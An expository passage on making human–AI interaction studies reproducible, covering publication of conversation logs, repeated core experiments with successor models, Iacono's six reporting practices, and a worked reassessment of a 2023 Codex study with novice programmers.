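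### Saving the conversations

The *Guidelines* recommend publishing full logs of what people wrote and what the model replied, along with any searches or other tools it used. As with interview transcripts, the reason to publish them is that the same person or chatbot may answer differently two months later.

With logs, other researchers can measure properties nobody had in mind when the study began and feed old messages to a new model. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with more than 2,000 descriptions from their students. The same description can produce working code on one attempt and faulty code on the next, so they used an open model, StarCoder, to estimate how likely each description was to succeed. Doing this with Codex would have been very expensive.

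But a saved conversation is only partly reusable. If a new model answers the first message differently, the person's second message may no longer make sense. Researchers can therefore use logs to test how a new model responds to people's opening questions, but not whether people would check its answers.

The main drawback of sharing full conversation logs is the risk to privacy. People tell assistants about health problems and family conflicts, and they may be identifiable even after their names are removed. Participants may also hold back if they know that strangers will read the conversation. When researchers can't share full logs, the *Guidelines* require them at least to summarise and describe the exchanges.

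### Repeating a small core study

Researchers could choose one or two central comparisons and repeat them with each new generation of models, using the same tasks, outcome measures and recruitment method. This would avoid gaps like the 28 years between the two politeness experiments.

A small study has to limit its conditions rather than its participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 in d from one round to the next, a study with two equal groups needs about 700 participants in each round. With 200 per round, it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.56 or more.

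Each round should also include the previous model if it is still available. Suppose that confident wording has an effect of 0.5 with one model in 2026 and 0.2 with its successor in 2028. The drop may be due to the change of model, or people may have become warier. If the old model still produces an effect of 0.5 in 2028, the change of model probably explains the drop. If its effect has also fallen to 0.2, people have probably changed. METR's pilot likewise compared an older Claude model directly with a newer one.

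Researchers who study over-reliance should keep the rule for choosing questions but not necessarily the questions themselves, because newer models may get the old ones right.

Rebuilding a study from its published description takes considerable work, according to the review of earlier replication projects in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026). The paper turns study procedures into programs that others can run again, with language models in place of the human participants.

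The programs could make it cheaper to repeat a study, but simulated participants can't replace people. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) simulated the participants of randomised trials with GPT-4o and four open models. Models trained on quantitative data could reproduce the outcomes without learning how the interventions changed them. For example, if 60% of people get vaccinated without a reminder and 66% with one, a simulation that gives 63% for both groups is within three points of each outcome but shows no effect from the reminder.

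### Six reporting practices

Iacono proposes six practices to help readers judge how far a result still applies:

1. State what kind of claim the study makes: a dated observation, a claim about what current models can do, a claim about how a product behaves, or a finding about people or institutions that should outlast one generation of models.
2. Publish "Model Facts", including the exact version, the dates of testing, how the researchers accessed the model, its settings, the system prompt and any tools.
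3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and other changes since the data were collected, and on which conclusions they might affect.
4. For important claims that are likely to change, decide in advance on a small set of cases to retest with a successor.
5. Leave the original analysis intact and publish any retest as a dated addition, even if it weakens or reverses the conclusion.
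6. Name an event or date that will prompt a review, and write about results in dated terms, such as "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024", instead of "large language models".

The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, matters because even small changes in its wording can alter the model's replies. Most companies don't publish the system prompts of their chat products, and those that do change them between releases. Later readers can at least tell from the date of testing which release a study might have used.

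Tools can matter as much as the model. The *Guidelines* give the example of ChatGPT and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, which use the same underlying models but produce very different outputs because Copilot automatically adds material from the user's project. Similarly, a model with web search can look up a car's dimensions, so it may give people fewer wrong answers to follow than the same model without web search.

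Authors can't always supply these details. Iacono used GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT to help write the paper that proposes the practices, but could not report the exact version because ChatGPT did not display it.

The small retest may also overstate the overall change, because Iacono recommends including difficult and borderline cases, which are the most likely to change. Nobody has tested whether such retests predict the result of repeating the whole study. For an experiment on people, running the old questions through a new model shows only how the answers have changed. Researchers would need new participants to find out whether people respond differently.

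### Reading an older study

Most existing studies had none of these safeguards, so readers have to work out how much of each finding still applies. They can start with what the researchers varied, then list the conditions the result depended on, check which of those have changed, and look for a single test that would separate the remaining explanations. The Codex experiment is useful for practising these steps. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from it that beginners struggle to get working code from a model, even for problems at their own level.

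Each student attempted eight of 48 problems, and the researchers varied which problems they got and in what order. They did not vary the model, and no group wrote code unaided. The main result, that students eventually solved 57% of their problems, therefore shows how well beginners did with Codex but not whether it helped or hindered them.

The result depended on the model, the interface and the students. Codex solved 46% of the problems on a standard programming test, and GPT-4 solved 67%. The students saw examples of what the code should do, but the model received only their description and the first line of the code, which names the function and its inputs. The students couldn't edit the code, but the software told them whether it worked. They had completed one programming course, mostly before such models were common. Those who took part in the final month did significantly better, perhaps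 because they had more experience with ChatGPT or had taken the course more recently.

Newer models write better code, students can paste the examples into an assistant and discuss its mistakes, and many now arrive with experience of using one. Students still have to explain what the code should do, but a better model may be able to work from a vaguer explanation. The researchers had confirmed that Codex could solve every problem when given a suitable description, so the failures were not simply due to problems it couldn't solve. Reweighting the old results can't show how much a better model would help, because every student used the same model.

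Running the students' saved descriptions through a current model would be an easy first check. However, the published problems may have been in the model's training data, and the old descriptions can't show how students would respond to the current model's errors.

A better test would recruit new students who have completed one course and randomly assign them to StarCoder or a current model. StarCoder is nearly as capable as Codex and can still be downloaded. Everyone would use the original interface, and half of the problems would come from the old study while the other half would be new but similarly difficult. With 60 students per group and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in students' scores, the margin of error for the difference between groups would be about nine points.

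If students with StarCoder again solved a little over half of the problems and students with the current model solved nearly all, the old result mainly reflected the limits of Codex. If both groups did poorly, beginners still have trouble describing what they want. If students with StarCoder did much better than those in 2023, the students have probably changed, since StarCoder is slightly weaker than the model it replaces.
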